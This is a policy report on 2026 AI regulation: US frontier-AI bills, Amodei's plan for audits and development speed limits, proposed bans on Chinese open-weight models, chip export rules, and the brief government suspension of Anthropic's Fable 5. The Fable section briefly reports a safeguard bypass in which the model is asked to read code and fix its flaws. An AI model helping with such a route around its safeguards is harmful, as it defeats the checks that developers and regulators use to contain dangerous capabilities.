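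The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would impose requirements that get stricter as developers get larger, including risk assessments, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) quotes its sponsor as saying that it focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. American AI legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November.

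In June, Anthropic published its own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. According to The Decoder, evaluators would not be allowed to have financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them would stop companies from picking the most lenient. The rules would at first apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and later to models above a certain level of ability. Ability would be harder to measure than computation, but an ability threshold would cover an efficiently trained model that falls below the computation threshold.

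Amodei wrote in June that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The government can reverse the release of a closed model, but it can only block an open one before publication, so that decision has to rely on tests done beforehand. If someone later found that a published model could help design a virus, officials could order American websites to delete the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, but they couldn't find every private copy.

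An American law also wouldn't bind a developer in Beijing that published weights from a server in China. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, which means China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might cooperate on biological weapons, because they threaten China too.

### Amodei's legislative plan

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving itself, and would regulate the general pace of frontier development, partly through the 60-to-90-day wait discussed earlier. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

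Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so that part of the plan would add little burden. The speed limits could burden the company much more because it would have to delay its own models. The limits would also apply before a developer decided whether to publish a model's weights, so an American developer of a very strong open model should face them too. Moonshot and DeepSeek would not, unless China adopted similar rules. The plan is therefore a poor way for Anthropic to escape competition from open models, since the strongest come from companies the plan wouldn't cover.

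The plan would do nothing about existing copies. At most, it could give defenders more time before stronger models arrived, and only if Chinese developers slowed down too. Amodei therefore wants coordination with China and welcomes American steps to set up a hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders support a bill on AI's risks but may meet resistance from the White House.

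### A ban on Chinese models

The US government considered four ways to restrict Chinese models in 2025. It could add their developers to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. It could also issue an official warning against using the models, impose supply-chain rules, or require American hosts to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who wanted less regulation blocked all four, but several of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 revived interest in restrictions. Just Security lists further options from 2026, including the use of emergency economic powers and a ban on the models in government systems.

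A broad ban would help OpenAI, Anthropic, and American open-weight developers such as Reflection. It would hurt the many businesses that use cheaper Chinese models. According to the Mozilla figures that Hall cites, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. Researchers would lose models whose inner workings they can study, which Venkatasubramanian called a "big problem for doing research." Depending on its wording, a ban could have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion.

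A full ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because people can download the weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. The government could inspect cloud companies and its own contractors, and a large listed company would probably obey without an inspection, but someone running Kimi on a private server would be hard to find. Officials would also have to decide whether the ban covered an American company's model built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen. Exempting such models would let users avoid the ban with a little extra training, while covering them would require someone to trace the origins of thousands of models.

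By mid-October the US government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower restrictions on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences against distillation. In one such defence, Anthropic now prevents users from editing conversation history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

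In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on AI chips instead. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule increases scrutiny of sales to data centres abroad that rent out computing power. This could slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, but it can't affect the weights people already have. The rule fits Khawam's (2026) argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are a good chokepoint because, unlike weights, they can't be copied for free.

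### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government's strongest action against a commercial model in 2026 was against a closed one. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could do the same, and that recalling models for such narrow weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases. It still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models,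 but through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic at first limited customers to half their normal weekly use.

If Fable had been an open-weight model, the same order could have stopped Anthropic's own service and perhaps those of other American hosts, but anyone with a copy could have kept running it. This supports both sides of the dispute. A closed laboratory can withdraw a dangerous model within hours, which would be very valuable in a real emergency. But the government can also order a laboratory to withdraw a harmless model, and customers who depend on that model have no protection.

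The episode also gives developers a bad incentive to give up control of their models. Anthropic was easy to regulate because it had kept control, and a developer that had not would have lost less. If officials act only against models they can switch off, they make closed release commercially riskier without reducing the danger from open weights.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has drafted its own export controls, which exempt technology that is already public, so officials wouldn't have to track down existing copies of Kimi or DeepSeek around the world. Officials would have to control new models before publication, while the developer still had the only copy and was subject to Chinese law.

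The effect on competition depends on how officials treat new open releases. If officials allow these releases quickly, little will change for American users. If they hold back the weights of the strongest models, American companies could no longer host the newest Kimi model themselves, even if Moonshot still sold access through its API. That would give OpenAI and Anthropic some of the relief from cheap competitors that they would have gotten from an American ban.
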